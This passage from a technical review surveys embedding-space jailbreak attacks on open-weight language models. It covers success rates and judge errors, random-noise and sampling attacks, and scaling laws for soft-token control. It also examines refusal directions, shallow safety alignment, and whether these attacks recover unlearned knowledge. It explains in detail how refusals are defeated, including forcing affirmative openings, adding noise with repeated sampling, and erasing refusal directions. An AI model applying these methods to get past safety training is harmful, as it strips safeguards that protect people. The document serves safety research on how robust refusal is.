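The keyword list may also explain why most of the 2024 attacks on Mistral failed on the same twelve requests. The universal attacks on that model stayed at 97.7%, or 508 out of 520. Eleven of the twelve requests contain the word "illegal", and the target opening restates the request, so the word would appear in the reply too. Li and colleagues found that a keyword list from the same earlier paper treats "illegal" as a sign of refusal. A fully compliant reply to these requests would then have counted as a refusal.

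Because keywords were unreliable, Schwinn and colleagues also measured toxicity with a classifier. The attacks significantly raised toxicity scores for every model except Vicuna. In a universal attack on Llama 2, toxic replies were more common when the attack's loss was lower, which suggests that lowering the loss does make replies more toxic. But the classifier mostly detects explicit language and often missed subtler harm, so it could easily fail to flag dangerous instructions written in a neutral tone. Replies produced under attack were also more predictable to a language model than ordinary ones. This is some evidence that they weren't gibberish, although repetitive text is predictable too.

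AI judges also make errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies the judge flags. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall between 0.06 and 0.65. The true success rate is the reported rate multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.65, a reported 18% would correspond to about 25%. Requiring two judges to agree reduces false alarms but can only lower recall, so the judged rates in the table may be too low.

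False alarms matter more when an attack gets many tries and a single success is enough. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe replies has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of twenty independent safe replies. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that relies on many tries had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

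### Newer models

Refusal training has not made newer small models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B (both from 2024), safe from these attacks. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) report that the attacks succeeded on about 95% of harmful requests for the Gemma model and 94% for the Llama model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, tested six models, including the 2025 models Phi-4-mini and SmolLM3. They ran each of 100 requests twenty times, counting any harmful reply as a success. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the replies, and the researchers read every reply it marked as unsafe.

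| Model | Without an attack | With optimised soft tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 95% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 88% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 70% |
| Mean | 48% | 81% |

The average of 81% is a poor measure of how well the attack defeats refusals, because two of the models gave harmful replies to almost every request without the attack. Mistral-7B gave harmful replies less often under attack than when simply asked. For the three models that rarely complied without the attack, it raised the average rate of harmful replies from 12% to 76%.

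The two studies report very different results on Llama 3.1 8B, 94% in one and 58% in the other. Dubey and colleagues appended vectors to the request, as in the 2024 attack, while Easley and Farquhar changed the request's own embeddings and aimed for the start of an actual harmful answer. The studies also used different requests and judges.

Li and colleagues also developed an attack that changes the request's own embeddings. Their judges rated 72% to 79% of the resulting replies to the 520 requests harmful, compared with 18% to 49% for appended vectors. But the attack made up to four attempts per request, each with a different target. After the first attempt, its keyword success rate was lower than that of appended vectors on three of the four models, so the extra attempts may account for much of its advantage.

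The open-weight models in all these studies have at most 9 billion parameters and answered directly. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so an attack that controls the first few words may not control the conclusion. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) adapted soft-token attacks to OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, whose weights are not public, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. The models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer, such as 42.

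On nearly all of these tasks, the attack succeeded less often when the models spent longer reasoning, but it still worked with enough soft tokens. The results may not carry over to refusals, because the line between a harmful answer and a permissible one can be unclear, whereas an arithmetic problem has one right answer. When Zaremba and colleagues used another AI system to rephrase harmful requests in ordinary words, longer reasoning did not reliably stop this attack.

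### Did the successful attacks stay close to the original embeddings?

The low step count in the 2024 experiments fits the linear explanation but doesn't show that the successful change was local. Nine signed steps can move each number in an embedding by at most nine times the step size, and Schwinn and colleagues did not report how that distance compares with the embeddings' size.

Easley and Farquhar provide more direct evidence by comparing the embeddings produced by successful attacks, with no restriction on the perturbation, to the starting embeddings. The ratio of their lengths and their cosine similarity were both very close to 1, so the attacks had barely changed the vectors' length or direction. Easley and Farquhar had considered limiting attacks by distance, but decided that this left too little room to vary an attack's strength.

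A cosine similarity "very close to 1" can still allow a noticeable change. Two vectors of equal length differ by 14% of that length when their cosine is 0.99, and by 4.5% when it is 0.999. Image encoders can leave their linear range after much smaller relative changes. Easley and Farquhar also did not measure how well the starting gradient predicted the loss, so their result makes the linear explanation more plausible but does not confirm it.

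Li and colleagues penalised distance from the original embeddings, and rounding each attacked vector to the token with the highest cosine similarity always gave back the original prompt. This is weaker evidence of a small change than it seems, because a large random perturbation would also round to the original token. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a perturbation is nearly at right angles to the original vector and to most other token embeddings. Even if it is as long as the original vector, the perturbed vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the original and close to zero with an unrelated token.

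### Random noise also defeats refusals

Dubey and colleagues also ran each model repeatedly on the same request, adding fresh random noise to the request's embeddings each time. All six models eventually gave a harmful reply to each of the 100 requests. On four of the models, the noise was about as long as the embeddings or longer.

The model can still read a request through this much noise partly because the noise is spread over many dimensions. If an embedding has 4,096 numbers and the noise is twice as long as the embedding, the noise along any one fixed direction is typically only about 3% of the embedding's length. A feature that the model reads from a few directions could therefore survive. The experiment does not make clear why noise disrupts refusal more easily than it disrupts the model's reading of the request.

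This method uses no gradient, so defeating refusals doesn't require following one. The result is consistent with the prediction that random perturbations are far weaker than gradient steps of the same length, because the noise was very long and Dubey and colleagues did not match the lengths. For a prompt of twenty tokens with 4,096 numbers each, noise twice as long as the embeddings typically moves them along the gradient by only 0.7% of their length. If the boundary between refusing and complying were that close, noise could cross it even in a perfectly linear model, and a much smaller gradient step could too.

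However, as the noise grew in the experiment, harmful replies became more common up to a certain noise level and then became rarer, while garbled or irrelevant replies increased. A linear model would not show this decline. Random noise would push its score for refusing up as often as down, so the success rate for a request that it normally refuses would rise towards one half and stay there. The larger noise was evidently disrupting the model's processing in a way that a linear approximation can't describe.

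Repeated sampling contributed to the perfect score but was not enough by itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, twenty runs without noise produced a harmful reply to only 8% of requests, whereas twenty runs with noise did so for all of them. Repetition mattered more on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Noise succeeded on 93% of requests within twenty runs, compared with 95% for optimised soft tokens, and reached 100% only because the researchers allowed up to 160 runs for the remaining requests. They did not give the other attacks the same allowance in the main comparison, though they observed that extra runs didn't help those attacks, since the optimised vectors stayed the same from run to run and the replies varied little.

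The definition of harm also affects the comparison. Dubey and colleagues list eight cases in which noise succeeded and every other attack failed. Seven were requests for a personalised medical treatment plan or an investment-recommendation bot. These requests break the benchmark's rules, but a different judge might not consider every answer dangerous. Dubey and colleagues also counted partial compliance and repetitive harmful text as successes.

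Sampling helps attacks on text as well. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran several existing attacks but generated many replies instead of one. This raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computation, and could reach the same success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation. Many common optimisation methods had little effect on how harmful the replies were, so much of an optimised prompt's apparent success may come from the number of replies an attacker generates. Beyer and colleagues did not test embedding attacks, but Schwinn and colleagues' cumulative rates also benefit from repeated tries.

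### Gradient-guided and random token changes

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared gradient-guided token replacements in ordinary text with random ones at the same positions, measuring the average loss per token. Like GCG, the gradient-guided method checked the exact losses of a shortlist, here 50 replacements for each position, but it kept the one that raised the loss most.

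Gradient-guided token replacements raised the loss more than random ones in all six models, which were four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. In the smallest GPT-2, the loss on the original text was 3.92. Replacing up to 5% of the tokens raised it to 4.81 with random replacements and 5.38 with gradient-guided ones. Replacing up to 30% raised it to 8.52 with random replacements and 11.03 with guided ones. At both levels, the guided replacements raised the loss about one and a half times as much as the random ones.

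That is far below the 64-fold difference that the linear argument gives for a single vector of 4,096 numbers, but replacing a token moves its embedding much further than a small gradient step does. If the loss were linear over such distances, random replacements would raise and lower it about equally often, but on average they raised it a lot. The original text was already easy to predict, so almost any large change increased the loss.

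Much of the gradient-guided method's advantage came from checking exact losses. When Chan and colleagues reduced the shortlist to the single replacement that the gradient ranked highest, the loss at the 30% setting was 8.91, compared with 8.52 for random replacements. The gradient's first choice was therefore little better than chance at this distance, although the method may have changed fewer tokens than the random control because it rejects replacements that don't raise the loss. The experiment measured text prediction in small models and did not test whether gradients have a larger advantage over random changes in defeating refusals.

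## Do controlled dimensions or the geometry of refusal explain more?

Embedding-space attacks might succeed easily even if language models were far from linear. One possible explanation is that an attacker controls far more numbers than are needed to determine a short reply. Another is that refusal depends on a few internal features and mainly shapes the first few words of a reply, so the attacker has little to change. The first would help explain attacks aimed at any output, while the second applies only to refusals.

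### Fort's scaling law

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, turned the argument about surplus control into a formula. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^t$ possible continuations of length $t$, so picking out one of them takes $t\log_2V$ bits. The attacker adds a perturbation to the first $a$ embeddings of a text. Each embedding has $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each, which gives the attacker $adp$ bits to set. Fort's hypothesis is that fixing one output bit always takes the same number of input bits, $\chi$. The longest continuation the attacker can dictate, $t_{\max}$, then satisfies

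$$\chi\,t_{\max}\log_2V=a\,d\,p,$$

which rearranges to

$$t_{\max}=\kappa a,\qquad\kappa=\frac{dp}{\chi\log_2V}.$$

Fort calls $\kappa$ the attack multiplier and $\chi$ the attack resistance. The multiplier is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate with one controlled vector.

Fort drew both the text and the target continuation at random from the vocabulary, so a model's knowledge of language could not help. He then optimised the perturbation with gradients and measured the share of target tokens that the model ranked first when given the correct earlier ones. The reported $t_{\max}$ is the target length at which this share falls to one half. About half the tokens are wrong at that length, so "dictate" overstates the result.

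Take Pythia-1.4B, an open research model. Its embeddings have 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, so one vector contains 32,768 bits. Its vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, and choosing one takes about 15.62 bits. If every input bit fixed one output bit, a single vector could dictate about 2,100 tokens. Fort measured a multiplier of 128.4, so the resistance is

$$\chi=\frac{2048\times16}{128.4\times15.62}\approx16.3.$$

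The attacker therefore needs about 16 of the embedding's numbers for each output token.

The law also covers weaker attackers. If the attacker controls only a fraction $f$ of each vector, and one perturbation must produce a different target in each of $n$ texts, the reach should be $\kappa fa/n$. Results on Pythia-1.4B matched this closely. One vector reached 124 tokens and eight vectors reached 910, while one vector that had to work in eight texts at once reached 17 tokens in each.

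| Model | Numbers per embedding | Attack multiplier | Attack resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

Fort calls the resistance remarkably stable, at about 16 to 25 input bits per output bit. The Pythia models fit that range, but the other three are higher, with Phi-1 at 49. The three models with 2,048 numbers per embedding differ threefold in their multipliers, so width can't be the only factor. The models are also small and old by now, since *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) had already reported the same range.

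Using Pythia-70M, Fort compared this with an attack that replaced tokens at the start of the text one at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position. Forcing one output token took about eight replaced tokens, whereas perturbing one vector could force 24. The formula predicts that replacing a token forces about 0.2% as many output tokens as perturbing a vector, because a token gives the attacker 15.6 bits and a vector gives 8,192. Fort measured about 0.5%.

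The resistance was 8.3 input bits per output bit for the attack on words and 21.7 for the attack on vectors. Fort attributes the difference to the model having been trained to process tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. Fort also raises the possibility that models don't use all 16 bits of each number. If only about six of them mattered, the two resistances would be equal. The resistance therefore depends partly on how the computer stores numbers, so the count of 16 numbers per output token is easier to interpret.

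### How much text can one vector encode?

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, studied the same kind of control to find out how far text can be compressed. They optimised a single input vector until a model with fixed weights reproduced a chosen passage. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book with at least 99% accuracy, and 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. Results were about the same for fan fiction published after the model's release, so memorisation does not explain the book results.

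The limit depended on how surprising the passage was to the model rather than its length. For each model, one vector could lower the total loss on a passage by a roughly fixed amount, and the model reproduced the passage perfectly if its loss without the vector was below that amount. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from sixteen, which is 14 times as many.

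These results agree fairly well with Fort's for the models that both studies tested. On random words, one vector let Pythia-1.4B predict 144 more tokens correctly, compared with Fort's multiplier of 128. In both studies, the larger Pythia-2.8B did slightly worse than Pythia-1.4B.

Newer models are easier to control than the Pythia models Fort tested. On random words, one vector added 295 correct tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, 457 in Llama-3.2-3B and 623 in Llama-3.1-8B. With embedding widths of 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096, Fort's formula gives resistances of 6.5, 6.3 and 6.2. Kuratov and colleagues list a width of 4,096 for the 3B model and conclude that the 8B model makes better use of its vectors, but with the correct width, the difference on random text nearly disappears. Within this family, the number of tokens gained is almost exactly proportional to width, as Fort's law predicts. But the resistance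 is less than half of what Fort found for Pythia, so it isn't the same for all language models. Some of the gap may come from the test, because random words often split into several tokens and the later ones are easier to guess.

### Does counting dimensions compete with linearity?

Part of Fort's argument holds for any function. An attacker with $adp$ bits can produce at most $2^{adp}$ different inputs, and each input leads to one most likely continuation. To be able to reach every continuation of length $t$, the attacker needs at least $V^t$ inputs, so

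$$t\le\frac{adp}{\log_2V}.$$

This is the case $\chi=1$, and it doesn't show how to find the right input. A cryptographic hash function also has many inputs for each output, but it is designed so that trying one input gives no clue about which to try next. Surplus control makes an attack possible, but the attacker also needs a loss that gradient descent can lower. Local linearity would make that descent possible, and so would a smoothly curved loss.

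A linear model would follow a similar law, because an attacker who adjusts $N$ numbers can set up to $N$ independent linear outputs to chosen values. The finding that reach grows in proportion to the number of controlled vectors therefore can't show which explanation is right.

The number of dimensions plays a different role in each argument, however. In the linear argument, many small changes add up to a large effect on a single loss, and the limit on the size of each change is essential. Fort's law concerns how many separate outputs the attacker can choose at once. It does not require the model to be locally linear, and it has no term for distance, so it does not predict how small a successful perturbation can be.

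Kuratov and colleagues also ran a test that bears on linearity over long distances. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model to compress each 64-token passage many times from different random starting vectors. The vectors that worked for one passage were about as different from each other as from vectors for other passages. Every straight line they examined between two working vectors included points that produced errors.

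That could not happen if the model's raw scores were linear along the path. Let $s(e)$ be the lead of a target token over some rival token when the input vector is $e$. If $s$ is linear up to a constant and positive at two vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$, then

$$s\big(\lambda e_1+(1-\lambda)e_2\big)=\lambda s(e_1)+(1-\lambda)s(e_2)>0$$

for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The target token would stay ahead of every rival all the way along. So a single vector can control dozens of tokens in a model that is clearly nonlinear over the distances between solutions. The test doesn't rule out a nearly linear response over each short optimisation step.

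### Is refusal a single direction?

The second rival explanation is the geometry of refusal inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each one a direction in the residual stream on which refusal depended. Erasing the component along that direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding to it made them refuse harmless ones. They also found that one adversarial suffix suppressed this component in one model. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that the direction transfers across 14 languages.

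If refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations, an embedding-space attack only has to lower the component along that direction, not change the model's understanding of the request. But the existence of the direction doesn't show how far the input embeddings must move to lower that component. The distance depends on the slope between the embeddings and the later layers, so linearity could still matter. Controlled dimensions and the geometry of refusal can therefore both be part of the explanation.

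Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the claim that there is only one direction. They used gradients to search for whole sets of directions of the form

$$\lambda_1b_1+\lambda_2b_2+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N,\qquad\lambda_i\ge0,$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to each other and at least one $\lambda_i$ is positive. Such a set is a cone. They looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal, and found them with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, though this happened more slowly in larger Qwen models.

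Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles to each other were not independent, because erasing one also weakened the other in later layers. They attribute this to the network's nonlinear operations, but a linear layer could also cause it by mapping part of one direction onto the other. They then searched for and found several directions that didn't affect each other this way at any layer. Erasing several of these together had a larger effect than erasing one, which suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism.

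They also tested whether an attacker could reach such a direction from the input, using text suffixes optimised partly for this purpose. The suffixes weakened one of the independent directions, and the model then complied with 36% of harmful requests. Soft tokens should be able to do at least as much.

A single direction can also control refusal when the underlying structure is more complicated. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime or declining a question that lacks necessary information. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any one of them made the model refuse more requests of all kinds, with about the same balance between justified and unjustified refusals. The choice of direction mostly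 affected the style of the refusal.

This could happen if, for example, each direction were an equal mix of one shared component and one component of its own, with all the components at right angles to one another. Any two directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each would have a similarity of 0.71 with the shared component. Adding any of them would increase the shared component, but erasing one wouldn't necessarily remove every kind of refusal. After Joad and colleagues erased the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety.

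Other studies suggest that refusal is more than a set of fixed directions. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) treats it as a manifold, a continuous and possibly curved family of related directions. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a direction for a compliant persona that suppresses refusal even though it is far from opposite to the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, where exact opposites would have −1. The paper concludes that the persona doesn't simply cancel the refusal component, but the angle alone doesn't establish this, because a long enough persona vector would cancel some of that component. These studies are good evidence that refusal has several dimensions but weaker evidence that it is nonlinear, because a linear network can also have several interacting directions.

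Refusal may still depend on a small number of components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites studies that trace refusal in Llama models to about 50 attention heads, or attribute over 90% of the causal effect to 5% of a model's neurons. A mechanism this concentrated could be fragile whether or not its parts respond linearly.

### Refusal training and the first few words

An embedding-space attack usually aims at the opening words of a reply, which is also where refusal training has most of its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared refusal-trained models with the base models from which developers had made them. They gave both versions the same harmful requests and harmful answers, and measured how much the predictions differed at each position $k$ of the answer:

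$$D_k=\sum_{v}p_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before token $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The measure is zero when the two models agree exactly. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

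They also showed how much the opening matters by supplying it themselves. The base version of Llama 2, which has no refusal training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models evidently learn from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so refusal training can work well by teaching only the opening.

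The same tendency to continue a reply as it began can lead a refusal-trained model to comply with a harmful request when its reply doesn't open with a refusal. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. The affirmative openings that Schwinn and colleagues supplied in their 2024 experiments may therefore account for some of their successful attacks.

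Shallow training also reduces the amount of loss that an attacker has to remove. For a given target reply, refusal training raises the loss by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tuned}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}=\sum_{j}\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{p_{\text{tuned}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}.$$

If the two models nearly agree after the first few tokens, almost all of this increase comes from the first few terms. Suppose training lowers the probability of an affirmative first word from one half to one in a million and changes nothing else. The increase is then $\log(500{,}000)$, or about 13. In the compression experiments, one vector lowered the total loss on book passages by about 4,900 in Llama-3.1-8B. Undoing the refusal would take well under 1% of that reduction, which may be why one soft token was often enough in the 2024 attacks.

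Refusal training probably concentrates on the opening of a reply because of the data and the way models learn. Qi and colleagues point out that people rarely write examples of replies that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that training would penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that if a model strongly tends to continue as it began, later tokens contribute only a small gradient during training, so most of the learning happens at the start.

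The repeated openings may also explain why refusal has so few internal directions. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied how training on the first word of a refusal changes a model's activations. At the last layer, the gradient for training example $i$ is

$$g_i=Wp_i-w_{r_i},$$

where $p_i$ contains the model's predicted probabilities, $W$ holds one vector for every output token, and $w_{r_i}$ is the vector for the word with which the refusal starts. If every refusal starts with the same word, every gradient contains the same term $-w_r$, and training pushes the activations for all harmful requests in a similar direction.

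Labunets measures how varied the first words of refusals are with the stable rank of the matrix that records them. This equals $1/f_{\max}$, where $f_{\max}$ is the share of refusals that start with the most common word. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same word and 4 if they are split equally among four first words. In a model with 1 billion parameters, when first words were more varied, activation changes were less concentrated in one direction and erasing a single direction had less effect. This links the shallow training to the small number of features. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and an embedding-space attacker can change more than one direction.

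Different training can change this pattern. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a training schedule that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between positions 20 and 100 of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before it commits to a decision. The difference between the trained and untrained versions then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. An attack on the opening words would miss much of this difference, but attackers could target the decision instead, since overwriting it changed how safe the reply was.

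### Observations that tell the explanations apart

The explanations overlap, but each makes at least one prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Local linearity | The starting gradient predicts how much the loss falls at the distance where the attack succeeds |
| Surplus control | The attacker's reach depends on how many numbers the attacker controls and how much output they must fix, whatever the output says |
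| Few refusal features | Successful attacks on different requests weaken the same internal features, and an attack fitted to some requests works on others |
| Shallow refusal training | Once the model has written an affirmative opening, it complies even without the attacker's vectors |

The experiments with random text favour surplus control as an explanation of attacks in general. A single vector can make Pythia models produce a hundred arbitrary tokens, and weak refusals can't be the reason, because these models have no refusal training. Since a soft token can make a model produce arbitrary text, getting a chosen output from one is not enough to show that the model already knew it.

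Universal attacks on refusals are harder to explain by counting controlled dimensions. Schwinn and colleagues fitted vectors to 130 requests, each with its own affirmative opening as the target. If each opening had 20 tokens and the openings were as unrelated as Fort's random targets, the attacker would have to fix 2,600 tokens. With a resistance of 16 to 25, Fort's formula gives Llama 2 a multiplier of about 175 to 275 tokens per vector, so the attack would take roughly 10 to 15 vectors. A single vector was enough, and it worked on nearly 90% of requests it had not been fitted to. The affirmative openings resemble each other, so they need much less control than random text. But Fort's law doesn't explain why a vector should work on new requests, while a refusal mechanism shared by many requests does.

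The random noise attacks of Dubey and colleagues also suggest that refusals are fragile. Noise gives the attacker no choice of output, so surplus control can't explain why it works. If refusal depends on a few opening words, noise only has to disrupt those words occasionally, because the model then tends to continue as it began. Sampling many ordinary replies can work for the same reason, as Qi and colleagues note. However, the fragile part can't be a single direction alone, because Llama 2 refused compressed requests without it in Nguyen and Lin's test.

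Researchers could learn more by examining a model's internal state during an embedding-space attack. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse, and that the harmfulness signal can persist when a jailbreak suppresses refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn reveals a harmfulness signal in the model's state at that marker, and that this signal becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. If soft tokens mainly disable refusal, the harmfulness signal should remain strong during the attack. If it disappears, the soft tokens have probably changed how the model interprets the request.

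A more direct comparison would use two targets that the same model finds equally improbable, one an affirmative opening to a harmful request and the other an unrelated sentence. If surplus control explains the vulnerability, both targets should take about the same number of steps and about the same size of perturbation. If refusals are unusually fragile, the affirmative opening should take fewer steps and a smaller perturbation. Comparing the gradients at the starting point would then show whether the easier target has a steeper slope there or whether the difference appears only further from that point.

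## Do embedding attacks recover unlearned knowledge or put the answer in?

When a model under attack outputs a fact that unlearning was supposed to remove, the fact may have come from the model's weights or from the attacker's vectors. Unlearning has failed only if the fact came from the weights. Schwinn and colleagues kept the answers out of their attack, and their results are good evidence that one unlearned model still contained some of the knowledge its developers had tried to remove, though it is less clear how much.

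### The Harry Potter and TOFU tests

Schwinn and colleagues attacked a public version of Llama 2 that its developers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. They used GPT-4 to write 55 questions with short answers that a keyword search could detect. Without an attack, ordinary Llama 2 answered 19 questions correctly (34.5%) and the unlearned version answered 2 (3.6%).

The attack's target for each question was an affirmative opening that did not contain the answer. Before the attack, the unlearned model responded to a question about the village near Hogwarts by describing an invented series about a boy named Harry Snow. Under attack, its reply began "Indeed, the village is named" and correctly named Hogsmeade.

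The attack ran for 100 steps. The researchers generated a reply after every step and counted a question as answered if any reply contained the keyword. They also tried reading text from the model's intermediate layers.

| Attack | Text read from | One vector | Five vectors | Twenty vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Last layer | 20.0% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Individual | All layers | 25.5% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
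| Universal | Last layer | 25.5% | 25.5% | 16.4% |
| Universal | All layers | 30.9% | 30.9% | 25.5% |

The best result was 30.9%, or 17 of 55 questions. One universal vector, fitted to a quarter of the questions, elicited correct answers to 28.6% of the others. Adding vectors worsened the results or left them unchanged, which Schwinn and colleagues attribute to overfitting. An attack with more vectors may get better at producing the opening of the response without making the model more likely to continue with the right fact.

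The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, which a model can answer only after training on them. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the benchmark and then had it unlearn 1% of it by two methods. Gradient ascent makes the unwanted text less likely, and gradient difference does the same while also training the model to keep the rest. The researchers scored replies with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer. The attacks raised the scores from 0.28 and 0.26 to between 0.49 and 0.54.

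Word overlap is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. Suppose the correct answer is "Her father is a baker from Lima" and the model replies "Her father is a florist from Rome". The sentences share five of seven words, a score of 0.71, although the reply gets both facts wrong. An attack that only made the model answer in a full sentence could therefore raise the score. Schwinn and colleagues did not run the attack on a model that had never seen the invented authors, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from knowledge.

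### What a hundred tries can show

Repeated sampling did almost as well as the best embedding attack. Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each Harry Potter question from the unlearned model, without optimising anything, and at least one reply was correct for 27.8% of questions. The attack answered about two more questions. Combining the two methods raised the figure to 38.2%, above the original model's 34.5%.

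The original model had only one try per question and might have scored well above 38.2% with 100, so that comparison doesn't show that the attack restored everything. The researchers also tried five randomness settings for the sampling and chose the one that scored highest on the same questions. The scores ranged from 7.3% to 27.8%.

Still, the successes were concentrated on a minority of questions, so they were not just the result of many random guesses. A sampled reply was correct 3.6% of the time on average. If every question had had that chance, 100 tries would have produced a correct answer to 97% of them, but the actual figure was 27.8%. Embedding attacks that had triggered the affirmative opening were correct 9.7% of the time, so the advantage of the optimised vectors is clearer in single replies than in the cumulative score.

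Counting an attack as successful if any try is correct also means using the answer key to choose among the replies. Choosing one reply out of $m$ can supply up to $\log_2 m$ bits of information, or 6.6 bits for 100 replies, which is enough to pick the right answer from 100 equally plausible ones. This matters little for a name like Hogsmeade, which a model that had never encountered the Harry Potter books is unlikely to produce by chance, but it could matter a lot for a year or a blood type.

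An attacker who wants harmful text can recognize a useful reply, but someone looking for an unlearned fact doesn't know which of 100 different answers is right. The share of questions whose most common answer is correct would better measure what that person could learn. The cumulative score suits a stricter goal, such as ensuring that a model never reveals a person's address.

### Soft tokens can supply the answer

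Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that these attacks are too powerful to show what a model knows. They optimised soft tokens to make a model produce the full text of a given answer, starting with a few tokens and doubling the number whenever the optimisation failed. If unlearning had worked, the unlearned model should have needed more soft tokens than one that still knew the answer.

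They used TOFU to compare a base model that had never seen the invented authors, a version trained on them, and versions that had then unlearned some of them by seven methods.

| Model | Soft tokens needed, Llama 2 | Soft tokens needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, range over seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

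None of the differences was statistically significant. With more optimisation steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer. Chen and colleagues then had the models produce strings of random characters, which no training set is likely to contain. One soft token could elicit 150 characters, and ten could elicit over 400.

This is well within what a vector can hold. A string of 150 characters drawn from a set of 94 contains about 980 bits, while one Llama 2 embedding stored in 16-bit numbers has 65,536. Fort's scaling law and the compression experiments of Kuratov and colleagues lead us to expect the same result.

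But the number of soft tokens is a crude measure. The standard deviations were about as large as the averages, and because the number doubled after each failure, a small difference in difficulty could easily have gone unnoticed. Knowledge might still have reduced the number of optimisation steps or the size of the perturbation. The base model's result is still decisive against this kind of audit, because the attack produced the answers even though the model had no knowledge of the authors to recover.

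### Where the answer came from

Chen and colleagues used the answer itself as the optimisation target, so optimisation could encode it in the embedding vectors. Schwinn and colleagues instead used a response opening that didn't contain the answer, so the target gave no direct information about which answer was right.

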